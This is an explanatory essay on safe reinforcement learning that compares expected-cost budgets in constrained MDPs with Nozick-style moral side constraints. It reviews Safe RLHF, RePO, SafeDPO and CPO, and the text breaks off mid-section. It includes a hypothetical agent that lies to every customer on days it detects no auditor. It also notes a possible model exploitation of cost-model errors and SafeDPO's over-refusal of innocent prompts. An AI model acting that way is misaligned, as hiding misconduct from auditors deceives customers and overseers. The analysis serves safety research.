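# Expected-cost constraints in reinforcement learning as encodings of moral prohibitions

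## What is a cost budget, and what is a moral side constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which goes up whenever the agent does something its designers want it to avoid. The designers set a budget, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within that budget. Engineers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

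Many moral philosophers hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are forbidden however much good they would do. A side constraint, a term Robert Nozick made standard in 1974, is a moral limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. Cost budgets and side constraints look similar because both limit how an agent may pursue a goal. A designer who wants an AI system never to lie or never to hurt anyone will probably try a CMDP first, because it is the standard tool, but it is less clear that a CMDP can express an absolute prohibition.

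### The constrained Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a world that changes in steps. At each step, the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The process is called "Markov" because how the world reached its present state doesn't affect what comes next. Each step also yields a reward $r(s,a)$, which may be negative. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might have the agent go left with probability 0.7 when the road forks.

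Rewards add up over time, but later ones count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that lies ten steps ahead counts as about 3.5. Chance enters through the starting state, the moves of the world and the policy itself, so nobody can promise a particular total. The agent therefore maximises the expected total, meaning the average over everything that might happen:

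$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) argues that it is often more convenient to specify a reward and constraints separately than to put everything that matters into the reward. Its example is a robot arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory. An agent free to explore without limits might damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people working nearby, and a reward that measures only how well the assembly goes would not account for these harms.

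So the CMDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which charges a number for each violation, and a budget $d$. The agent's problem becomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

The agent maximises expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost within a budget, $d$. A policy is feasible if its expected discounted cost is at most $d$, and strictly feasible if that cost is less than $d$.

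A violation here is any act or state of the world to which the cost function assigns a positive cost. A lie is an example of an act. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process whose temperature must stay under a maximum. There the cost attaches to a state, the overheated plant, regardless of who or what caused it. Designers can also use several cost functions, each with its own budget.

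Papers differ in how they define and total costs. Achiam and colleagues let a cost be any real number, so a negative cost could in principle restore the budget that a violation had used up. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps every cost between zero and a fixed maximum, which fits morality better, since telling the truth one day does not entitle anyone to lie the next. It also adds up costs without discounting over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

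The inequality applies to the policy as a whole rather than to any single action. It requires the policy's cost, averaged over everything the agent might do, to stay within $d$. Achiam and colleagues accordingly describe the constraints as ones that "restrict the set of allowable policies". They also note that, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. An agent following such a policy does not keep count of its past violations.

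The form comes from operations research, the mathematics of running queues, networks and warehouses. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists applications taken from Altman, including routing telephone and data traffic, scheduling hospital admissions and maintaining infrastructure.

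In settings like these, a limit on an average is often what the manager wants. A hospital can tolerate an occasional long wait if waits are short on average. Chen and colleagues add that the CMDP is only one way to model a problem with several objectives, and that it is attractive because people can analyse it and compute with it. That is a good reason to use it, but it is unrelated to ethics. Safe reinforcement learning adopted this form almost unchanged, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem with the same two sums and the same inequality.

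### Rights as goals and rights as constraints

Nozick drew his distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book about how much a state may rightly do. He was considering someone who cares about rights above everything else yet supports a state that protects only the people who pay for protection. This position looks inconsistent, because someone who puts rights first would seem to want the state to prevent as many violations as it can, for everybody. Nozick replied that this objection rests on the assumption that a moral concern can work only as a goal.

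Respect for rights can be treated as a goal. A person might count violations of rights, perhaps weighting the graver ones more heavily, and try to minimise the total. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". It keeps the structure of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, but replaces maximising happiness with minimising violations. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is rampaging through part of a town, killing and burning. Someone could avert the worst of it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent of the crime. That would violate one person's rights, but the rampage will violate the rights of many, so someone with this violation-minimising goal would have to punish the innocent man.

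Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints on action. A person may pursue whatever goal he has, but only by choosing "among those acts available to you that don't violate constraints C". The constraints rule out punishing the innocent man, whatever the mob is about to do.

A goal and a constraint can share the same list of wrongs, and even the same ranking of them, but they require different things of people. Immanuel Kant told people never to treat humanity simply as a means. Nozick remarks that if Kant had thought of this as a goal, he would have had to write, "So act as to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". Anyone who followed that instruction might have to use one person to stop others from using several.

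Lecture notes from Pomona College describe a sheriff who can save ten innocent people from a riot by executing one. As the notes explain, Nozick's view forbids the sheriff to kill the innocent but does not require him always to protect them, so he does not face two conflicting constraints. He may save the ten if he can do so without killing an innocent person. Side constraints of this kind mostly prohibit actions, so an agent can usually satisfy all of them at once by refraining from those actions.

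Nozick asked why, if it matters so much that nobody violates C, we should accept a constraint that leaves more violations in the world instead of aiming for fewer. His answer was that people are separate. It makes sense for a person to put up with some pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. But there is no larger being called society that undergoes a sacrifice for its own later good. When the sheriff executes one person for the sake of ten, he uses that person for the benefit of others.

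Many philosophers find this unsatisfying. Scheffler (1985) saw an air of paradox around the idea. He used the term "agent-centred restriction" for roughly what Nozick had in mind, and defined it as a restriction that it is sometimes wrong to violate even when doing so would minimise the total number of violations of that same restriction and would have no other morally relevant consequences. This definition can be used to test an agent's instructions in a situation where one violation would prevent several. If the agent would commit the violation by following its instructions, they do not contain a side constraint in this sense.

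Nozick knew that the line between a goal and a constraint could blur. In a footnote, he imagines someone who gives infinite negative weight to his own violation of a right, so that no number of prevented violations could outweigh it, and who then says he is only pursuing a goal. Nozick thought this was a gimmick. In the same footnote, he also cites a 1968 textbook on nonlinear programming by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick, whose methods turn a constrained minimisation problem into a sequence of unconstrained ones. He found the book interesting both for its methods and for how little they might illuminate morality. Similarly, Chen and colleagues solve CMDPs using ordinary Markov decision processes without a constraint.

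Side constraints belong to deontology, the family of moral theories on which some choices are wrong however good their effects. The rival family, consequentialism, judges choices by the states of affairs they bring about. Deontologists disagree about what a constraint is directed at and what stakes, if any, can override it, and the terms they use in these disagreements are useful for analyzing a cost budget.

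A constraint is *agent-relative* if it is directed at the agent's own acts. It gives the sheriff a reason not to kill the innocent man without making him responsible for limiting the number of killings in town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) compares such constraints to the duties of parents, who have obligations to their own children that other people do not share.

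A constraint is *time-relative* if it applies to what the agent does now, not to the agent's total violations over time. Suppose a woman can keep herself from killing five people later only by killing one person today. All six killings would be hers, so agent-relativity alone does not determine what she should do. Johnson (2019) argues in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* that constraints are relative to the time as well as to the agent, and rejects the view that she may act to minimise her own violations.

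*Absolutism* is the view that a constraint never gives way. Absolutists take literally the saying Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish". *Threshold deontology* is the view that a constraint holds until enough is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, a person may not torture an innocent man to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. Rawling's *Deontology* likewise describes a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of act up to a certain threshold. Critics ask why the threshold should be one number of lives and not a slightly different one, and threshold deontologists have had trouble answering.

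Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether his constraints were absolute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that his chapter slides from "to some extent" to "entirely", and threshold deontologists and absolutists disagree about exactly that difference.

### A sales agent with a budget for lies

A small example can be used to compare the budget with the prohibition. An AI sales agent deals with one customer per episode. It identifies which of three types the customer is, then either tells the truth about the product or lies. Lying earns 10 units more profit than telling the truth with a type A customer, 4 more with type B and 1 more with type C. Type A makes up 2% of customers, type B 10% and type C 88%.

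This example is a CMDP in which the states are the three types of customer, the actions are lying and telling the truth, and the reward is the extra profit. Every episode ends after one customer, so the discount factor has no effect. Each lie has a cost of 1, so the expected cost per episode is the probability that the agent lies to the next customer. The budget for this expected cost is 0.05.

Write $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ for the probability that the agent lies to a customer of each type. Its problem is then:

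$$\max\; 0.2\,p_A + 0.4\,p_B + 0.88\,p_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.02\,p_A + 0.1\,p_B + 0.88\,p_C \le 0.05$$

The 0.2 in the objective is type A's 2% share times the gain of 10, and the other numbers are calculated the same way. Without a cost budget, the agent would lie to everyone and gain 1.48 per customer.

Out of 100 customers, on average 2 are type A, 10 are type B and 88 are type C, and the budget allows 5 lies. Every lie uses the same amount of budget, so the best policy is to tell the lies that gain the most. Lying to both type A customers uses 2 lies and gains 20. The other 3 lies go to type B customers, which means lying to 30% of them, and gain 12. No budget is left for type C. Lying to all 88 type C customers would gain more than lying to every type A and type B customer together, but each of those lies would gain only 1.

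| Customer type | Customers per 100 | Gain per lie | Lies per 100 customers, best policy | Gain per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 88 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 5 | 32 |

No other feasible policy does better. Moving a lie from a type A customer to a type B customer loses 6, moving one from a B to a C loses 3, and leaving a lie unused loses at least 4. A sixth lie would go to another type B customer and add 4. This gain is called the multiplier of the constraint.

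The 30% may look strange, because the agent can lie to one type B customer and tell the truth to another with the same needs and the same money, purely by chance. The agent randomises because of the budget. Lying to every B would take 10 lies per 100 customers, which is too many, so an agent that could not randomise would lie only to type A and get 20 instead of 32. Randomising is normal in CMDPs, but little of it is ever needed. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that a problem with M constraints, if it has a feasible policy at all, has an optimal one that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomising. The sales agent has one constraint and three kinds of customer, so four actions are enough: lie to A, tell C the truth, lie to B, and tell B the truth.

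The limit is firm in one respect. If every gain were multiplied by a thousand, the best policy would still be 5 lies per 100 customers, and no increase in profit would permit a sixth. An agent with only a fixed penalty for each lie would start lying more often long before gains grew that large. But the budgeted agent also lies to every customer of type A, and its specification ranks this policy above complete honesty. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* states that this form of constraint "provides only statistical safety guarantees" and does not prohibit individual violations. The sales agent keeps exactly to its budget, but that leaves open whether it is under a prohibition on lying.

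## Which violations does a budget on average cost allow?

The best policy for the sales agent tells its five lies per 100 customers where lying increases reward the most. Any other policy that tells five lies per 100 customers would also satisfy the constraint, because the constraint depends only on the expected total cost.

### What the expectation averages over

The expectation averages over chance, including the agent's own random choices, so a run can contain far more lies than the budget allows without breaching the constraint, as long as other runs contain few enough to keep the average within budget.

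The expected cost also adds up violations over time, usually with a discount. Discounting makes sense for profit, since money now is worth more than money later, but it makes a postponed lie count less than an immediate one. Suppose an agent talks to customers forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 per lie and a budget of 0.05. It could tell the truth for the first 51 steps and lie at every step after that. Its expected discounted cost would be $0.9^{51}/(1-0.9)$, about 0.046, which is within the budget. Designers can avoid this by adding up undiscounted costs over a run of fixed length.

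Expected cost weights each starting situation by how often it occurs. For a chatbot, the starting situation is the user's prompt. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for help poisoning somebody, each harmful answer has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.05 per prompt. A chatbot that helped every would-be poisoner would add only 0.001 to its average cost, or 2% of the budget. The designers limit the average over their training prompts, so if such requests are more common after release, the actual average will be higher.

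The constraint also averages cost over the people affected. In the sales example, a lie has a cost of 1 whoever hears it, so the agent could be honest with most customers and tell all its lies to the five in every hundred who speak the language badly. The designers could give each group of customers its own cost function and budget. The agent could then no longer tell all its lies to one group, but it could still choose whom to lie to within each group.

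### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a run is one working day with 100 customers, and the budget is an expected total of 5 lies a day, without discounting. A scattered policy lies to each customer with probability 5%, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing policy lies to all 100 customers on 5% of days and to nobody on the other days. Both policies average 5 lies a day, so both meet the budget.

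| | Scattered policy | All-or-nothing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lies per day | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that a given customer hears a lie | 5% | 5% |
| Days with at least one lie | 99.4% | 5% |
| Days with more than ten lies | 1.1% | 5% |
| Days with 100 lies | practically none | 5% |

The 99.4% is one minus the chance of 100 honest conversations in a row, $1 - 0.95^{100}$. Someone who wants the most days without lies will prefer the all-or-nothing policy, and someone who fears a scandal will prefer the scattered one. A customer who knows nothing about the day has no reason to prefer either. Both policies have the same expected cost, so optimizing under the budget will favor whichever earns more reward.

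An agent could arrive at the all-or-nothing policy naturally. Suppose an auditor listens in on 95% of days, and the agent can tell whether the auditor is there. An agent that lies to everyone when the auditor is away, and to no one otherwise, averages 5 lies a day. On the morning of an unaudited day, it is already certain to tell 100 lies, twenty times the budget. It still satisfies the constraint because the expected number of lies is averaged over audited days too.

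### When good conduct pays for bad

So far every cost has been zero or more. If costs can be negative, honest conversations can offset lies, even when the budget is zero. Suppose the designers assign a cost of 1 to each lie and −0.1 to each honest conversation. Nine lies add 9 to the total cost, and the other 91 conversations subtract 9.1. The agent can therefore lie to both type A customers and to seven of the ten type B customers, and offset those lies mostly by being honest with type C customers, where it had little to gain from lying.

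Negative costs are standard in one prominent use of CMDPs, the training of language models. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A single score has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. A full answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer may be more helpful than a refusal, in that it does what the user asked.

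*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore split the score in two. Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. The researchers used this data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Because it also learns from the harmlessness rankings, it tends to place a very safe response further below zero than a barely safe one.

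Dai and colleagues began with a strict requirement. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, they wanted to maximise the expected reward subject to

$$C(y,x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ the model may give.}$$

They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, since a model can give an enormous number of different responses to a single prompt. So they replaced it with a limit on the average:

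$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[C(y,x)\right] \le d.$$

(The paper's formula gives the limit the opposite sign.) The expected cost here is an average over prompts and over the randomness in generating a response. It hardly averages over time, because each run is one response to one prompt and the cost model scores it once, at the end.

When costs can be negative, the limit cannot by itself control the probability of harmful responses, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. If 90% of responses cost +1 and the other 10% cost −9, the average is zero. The method still worked well in practice. Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and ran for three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that it handled badly. The share of its responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

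### Testing for safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, and its responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a budget of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

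Their alternative, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so an extremely safe response is worth no more than a barely safe one. Safe responses train the model only to be more helpful, while unsafe responses train it to weigh helpfulness against harm, with a penalty on harm that grows as violations accumulate.

The most direct test, by Peng and colleagues, used prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. If the diagnosis is right, Safe RLHF should do little here, because the model is within budget from the start. Across five training runs with different random seeds, Safe RLHF brought no further improvement in safety. About a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end, compared with only a few under RePO.

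They also compared finished models, starting from Alpaca-7B and from Meta's smaller Llama3.2-3B. The comparison included Safe RLHF and SACPO, which also limits the average cost. The cost model counted a response as safe if its cost was at most zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o separately graded responses for safety from 0 to 10, and scores above 5 counted as safe.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
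|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama shows most clearly that a model can meet the budget on average and still give many unsafe responses. Its average cost was −6.92, against a budget of zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The unsafe responses all had positive costs, so the safe ones must have averaged below −9. SACPO's poor result on Llama has a different cause, since that model's average cost was over the budget.

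GPT-4o's percentages are much lower mostly because its prompts were harder. Only 100 of the 518 prompts came from the test set that the cost model had scored. On those 100, GPT-4o rated 73% of the Safe RLHF Llama's responses and 86% of RePO's as safe, close to the cost model's figures. A physical safety prompt might recommend holding soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. These prompts were hard for every method, and even RePO's responses were safe on only 49% of them.

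These numbers show that a model can be well within its budget and still give many unsafe responses. They are weaker evidence that offsetting was the reason. RePO also lowered Llama's average cost, from −6.92 to −12.43, and a model that is safer on average would probably give fewer unsafe responses under any method. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of clipping alone, but on Llama they also used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. The Alpaca results are stronger evidence of offsetting, because the average costs are close (−12.50 and −13.85) while the share of unsafe responses fell from 9.4% to 3.9%. However, the Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released, so the two models came from separate training runs.

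The scoring is also a weakness, because the same cost model guided the training and graded the results. A model that learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would look safer than it was. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that cost models of this type make systematic mistakes. When the cost model compares two harmless responses in training, it has to give the less harmless one a higher cost, and enough comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero. They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. It gave unsafe scores to a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith and to another that refused to help someone break into government databases. GPT-4o's verdicts are useful because they don't depend on the cost model, and they favour RePO over Safe RLHF on every set of prompts for both starting models.

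### Evidence from other models

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained versions of Llama-2-7B with different weights on cost and measured both the average and the spread of costs. Two versions met a budget of zero on average cost, and they called the one with the higher reward optimal. Its average cost was −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.70. The other version averaged −9.47, with a standard deviation of 12.41. If costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of the first version's responses would be unsafe (a cost above zero), compared with about 22% of the second's. Real costs may not follow a bell curve, but the comparison shows that a designer who chooses the highest reward within the budget may get a model that often produces unsafe responses. Liu and colleagues note that their objective emphasizes expected cost more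 than variance.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separate average cost from the share of safe responses more clearly in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They trained their own reward and cost models and started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Before safety training, its average cost was about zero, so it would roughly have met a budget of zero, but the cost model classified only 55% of its responses as safe. Safe RLHF with a budget of −10 raised this share to 93%. Another version, trained with weight only on the highest costs, reached 97%.

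That version gave more safe responses than the Safe RLHF model despite having a higher average cost. The higher cost rules out an explanation that Peng and colleagues' results leave open, that RePO simply made the model safer across the board. The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, an outside set of prompts written to provoke harmful responses. GPT-4o-mini rated this version less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 28.6% of pairs and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

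The 93% for ordinary Safe RLHF came with a budget of −10, which requires the model to be much safer on average than the boundary between safe and unsafe. In this experiment, that budget removed most of the unsafe responses. Designers who keep a budget on average cost can therefore reduce offsetting by setting it well below zero, but they must measure how widely the costs spread to know how far below.

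*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) restores the requirement that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. It treats a harmful response as if its reward were minus infinity, so no amount of good conduct elsewhere can make up for it. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch excessive caution, all of the SafeDPO model's responses to 200 unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. But it also wholly or partly refused 12.4% of 250 innocent prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO, which rules out compensation, was therefore the more restrictive method in this comparison, although Peng and colleagues had suggested that compensation makes some responses too restrictive while others stay unsafe. When human annotators judged answers to 100 questions from Safe RLHF's dataset, the two methods scored nearly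 the same on safety, with 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF.

Other recent work still limits average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even its limit on average cost, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. This makes the limit more reliable, but a user can infer little about a single response from a guarantee about the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also formulates the Safe RLHF problem as a limit on expected cost, but it leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward and cost while the model generates its response.

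### What clipping leaves in place

Clipping replaces negative values with zero, and the penalty depends on whether this happens before or after averaging. Pandit and colleagues clip after averaging. Their penalty, $\max(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0)$, applies only when the average cost is over the budget $d$. RePO clips each response's cost first and penalises $\mathbb{E}[\max(C, 0)]$. Suppose two responses have costs of −10 and +5, and the budget is zero. The average cost is −2.5, so clipping after averaging gives a penalty of zero. Clipping each cost first gives a penalty of 2.5, because the safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)". They chose it because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle.

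If no cost is negative, a budget on average cost also limits how often individual runs can have high costs. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a run's total cost reaches $k$ is at most $d/k$, where $d$ is the budget. With a budget of 5 lies a day, the agent can tell 50 or more lies on at most 10% of days. With a budget of 0.05 lies a day, it can lie on at most 5% of days. This guarantee fails if costs can be negative, because large enough negative costs on some days can offset any number of lies on the others.

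Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a low average cost is compatible with serious failures in a fixed share of cases, even when no cost is negative. Suppose the average may be at most 0.1, and any cost above 1 counts as a serious failure. If 9% of cases cost 1.1 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 0.099, which is within the limit even though 9% of cases are serious failures. Any positive budget allows some violations in this way.

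A positive budget per customer also lets an agent offset lies to some customers by dealing honestly with others, even without negative costs. The original sales agent had a budget of 0.05 lies per customer, or 5 lies for 100 customers. If the firm sends it another 88 customers of type C, the budget rises to 9.4 lies, and the agent can tell the additional 4.4 to type B. No type C customer hears a lie, and the average stays at 5%, but type B customers now hear more than twice as many lies as before. Similarly, Dai and colleagues trained on a mixture that included prompts unrelated to safety. Harmless answers to those prompts lower the average cost, which can allow more harmful answers to other prompts. In the sales example, a fixed limit on the total number of lies would prevent this, since new customers would not raise it.

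### Moral offsetting

Someone who takes a flight can pay to have the carbon it emits removed from the air. Philosophers have asked whether other wrongs can be offset in the same way, and their debate is directly relevant to whether good responses should offset bad ones.

*Can we offset immorality?* (2016) considers a person who eats a steak and then does at least as much good as the steak did harm. If harm is all that matters, this is at least as good as not eating the steak, even if the beneficiaries are unlike the victims. A budget on average cost rests on the same reasoning, since a safe answer to one user can offset a harmful answer to another. The essay then considers the objection that the person could have done the good deed and skipped the steak. Likewise, a chatbot that gives very safe answers to some prompts could also answer the others safely. The budget permits that policy, but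 the agent will choose it only if it earns at least as much reward as offsetting does.

*Moral Indulgences* (Chan and Crummett, 2019) considers people who do something that would normally be wrong and make up for it with a supererogatory deed (one beyond what duty requires) that does more good than the wrong did harm. Safe RLHF requires much less. A response earns credit just for being safe, which was already required, much as if someone defended a lie by citing the people he hadn't lied to.

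A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes hypothetical experts who would do the calculation and offer packages that offset a person's wrongdoing exactly, or with 5% or 10% to spare. According to the post, some kinds of action don't seem suitable for offsetting. In Safe RLHF, the cost model does the calculation. It assigns a finite cost to every response, so enough safe responses can outweigh any harmful one. The reward of minus infinity used by Kim and colleagues is one way to mark some responses as unsuitable for offsetting.

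The abstract of a 2022 talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* defends a form of offsetting, in which a person's past or future efforts for others can make it permissible to cause some harms. But it allows that such efforts may not justify breaking a duty owed to a particular person. The duty not to deceive a customer looks like such a duty. Carbon emissions are easier to offset because a tonne removed from the air can cancel a tonne put into it, possibly before anyone is worse off. If the sales agent lies to a type A customer and then tells the next twenty the truth, the first customer has still bought the product because of a lie.

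## How do learning algorithms enforce the budget, and how well?

The sales agent's problem is small enough to solve by hand. For larger problems in which the designers know all the probabilities and rewards, a computer can find the best policy by linear programming. Finding a policy for a robot or a chatbot is harder, because the policy is usually a neural network with thousands or billions of parameters and nobody can write down exactly how the environment behaves. A learning algorithm has to run the policy, estimate its expected cost from the results, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat.

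An agent trained this way may commit violations for three reasons. The budget may permit them, as it permits the sales agent five lies per 100 customers. Training may not have brought the agent within its budget yet. Or the algorithm may have underestimated the agent's cost. A perfect algorithm would eliminate violations from the last two causes, but not the permitted ones, because the designers' specification allows them.

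### Adjusting the price of a violation

The most common approach is primal-dual, or Lagrangian, training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, explains it with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. A fixed fine may not deter reckless driving if trips pay well enough, so the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

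The fine is the multiplier, λ. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and measures its average cost. It changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and it updates λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under budget, at a speed set by the learning rate α. It never goes below zero, because a negative λ would reward violations. The procedure is meant to reach a saddle point, where changing the policy alone cannot raise the expected reward minus the penalty, and changing λ alone cannot lower it.

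To see what can happen during training, suppose that in the sales example λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. That policy is to lie whenever the gain exceeds λ.

| Round | λ | Agent lies to | Lies per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0, then 0.95 | Everyone | 100 |
| 3–32 | Rises from 1.90 to 3.93 | Types A and B | 12 |
| 33 onwards | Moves up and down around 4 | Type A, and in some rounds type B | 2 or 12 |

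The agent is over budget for the first 32 rounds. In rounds 3 to 32 it exceeds the budget by 0.07 lies per customer, so λ rises by only 0.07 a round and is slow to reach 4, where lying to type B customers stops being worthwhile. After that, the agent lies to every type B customer in about 30% of rounds and to none in the others, which averages 5 lies per 100 customers. The best policy lies to 30% of type B customers all the time, but no single round produces it. If the designers stop training and release the agent, it will tell either 12 or 2 lies per 100 customers.

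Real training changes a neural network gradually, which makes the jumps less abrupt, but the delay and the swings remain. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the usual pattern: agents behave unsafely while λ is too small, and too cautiously once it has grown too large. Tuning can only partly fix this. Achiam and colleagues found that with a small α, λ rose too slowly to enforce the budget, while a large α made the agent overcorrect. They also tried starting λ at 1,000 on two simple tasks, which kept the agent within budget but could substantially reduce its reward.

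### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to be within budget. They first derived an update that guarantees this if the first policy is within budget. The update penalises each new policy for differing from the previous one, and when the discount factor is close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the policy barely changes. They therefore developed a practical approximation, constrained policy optimization (CPO).

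CPO starts each update by running the current policy, $\pi_k$. From these runs it estimates how much each action would add to the total reward, compared with what the policy does on average in the same state. This difference is the action's reward advantage, $A_r$. The cost advantage, $A_c$, is the same thing for cost. CPO then looks for a new policy that solves a local problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

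The actions in these averages come from the new policy, but the states come from the old one, because the algorithm has data only on states that the old policy visited. The estimates are therefore reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, which the second limit ensures. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's, and $\delta$ is the largest divergence allowed.

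Even this local problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters. For small changes, reward and cost are roughly linear in $x$ and the divergence is roughly quadratic:

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_c(\pi_k) - d) + b^{\top}x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, meaning the directions in which each increases fastest, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows. A network may have thousands of parameters, but the simplified problem has a dual with only two unknowns: the multiplier λ for the budget and a second multiplier η for the divergence limit. Once CPO has found these, the change is

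$$x = \frac{1}{\eta}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

So CPO also moves the policy towards a higher value of reward minus λ times cost. Unlike primal-dual training, it calculates λ afresh at each update instead of adjusting it gradually over many rounds.

Because the simplified problem is only an approximation, the proposed change may break one of the original limits. CPO checks this against its data and shortens the step until both limits hold, a procedure called a line search. Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no change within the divergence limit could bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step that reduces cost:

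$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

### What CPO guarantees

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far over budget a policy can be after an update that solves the local problem exactly:

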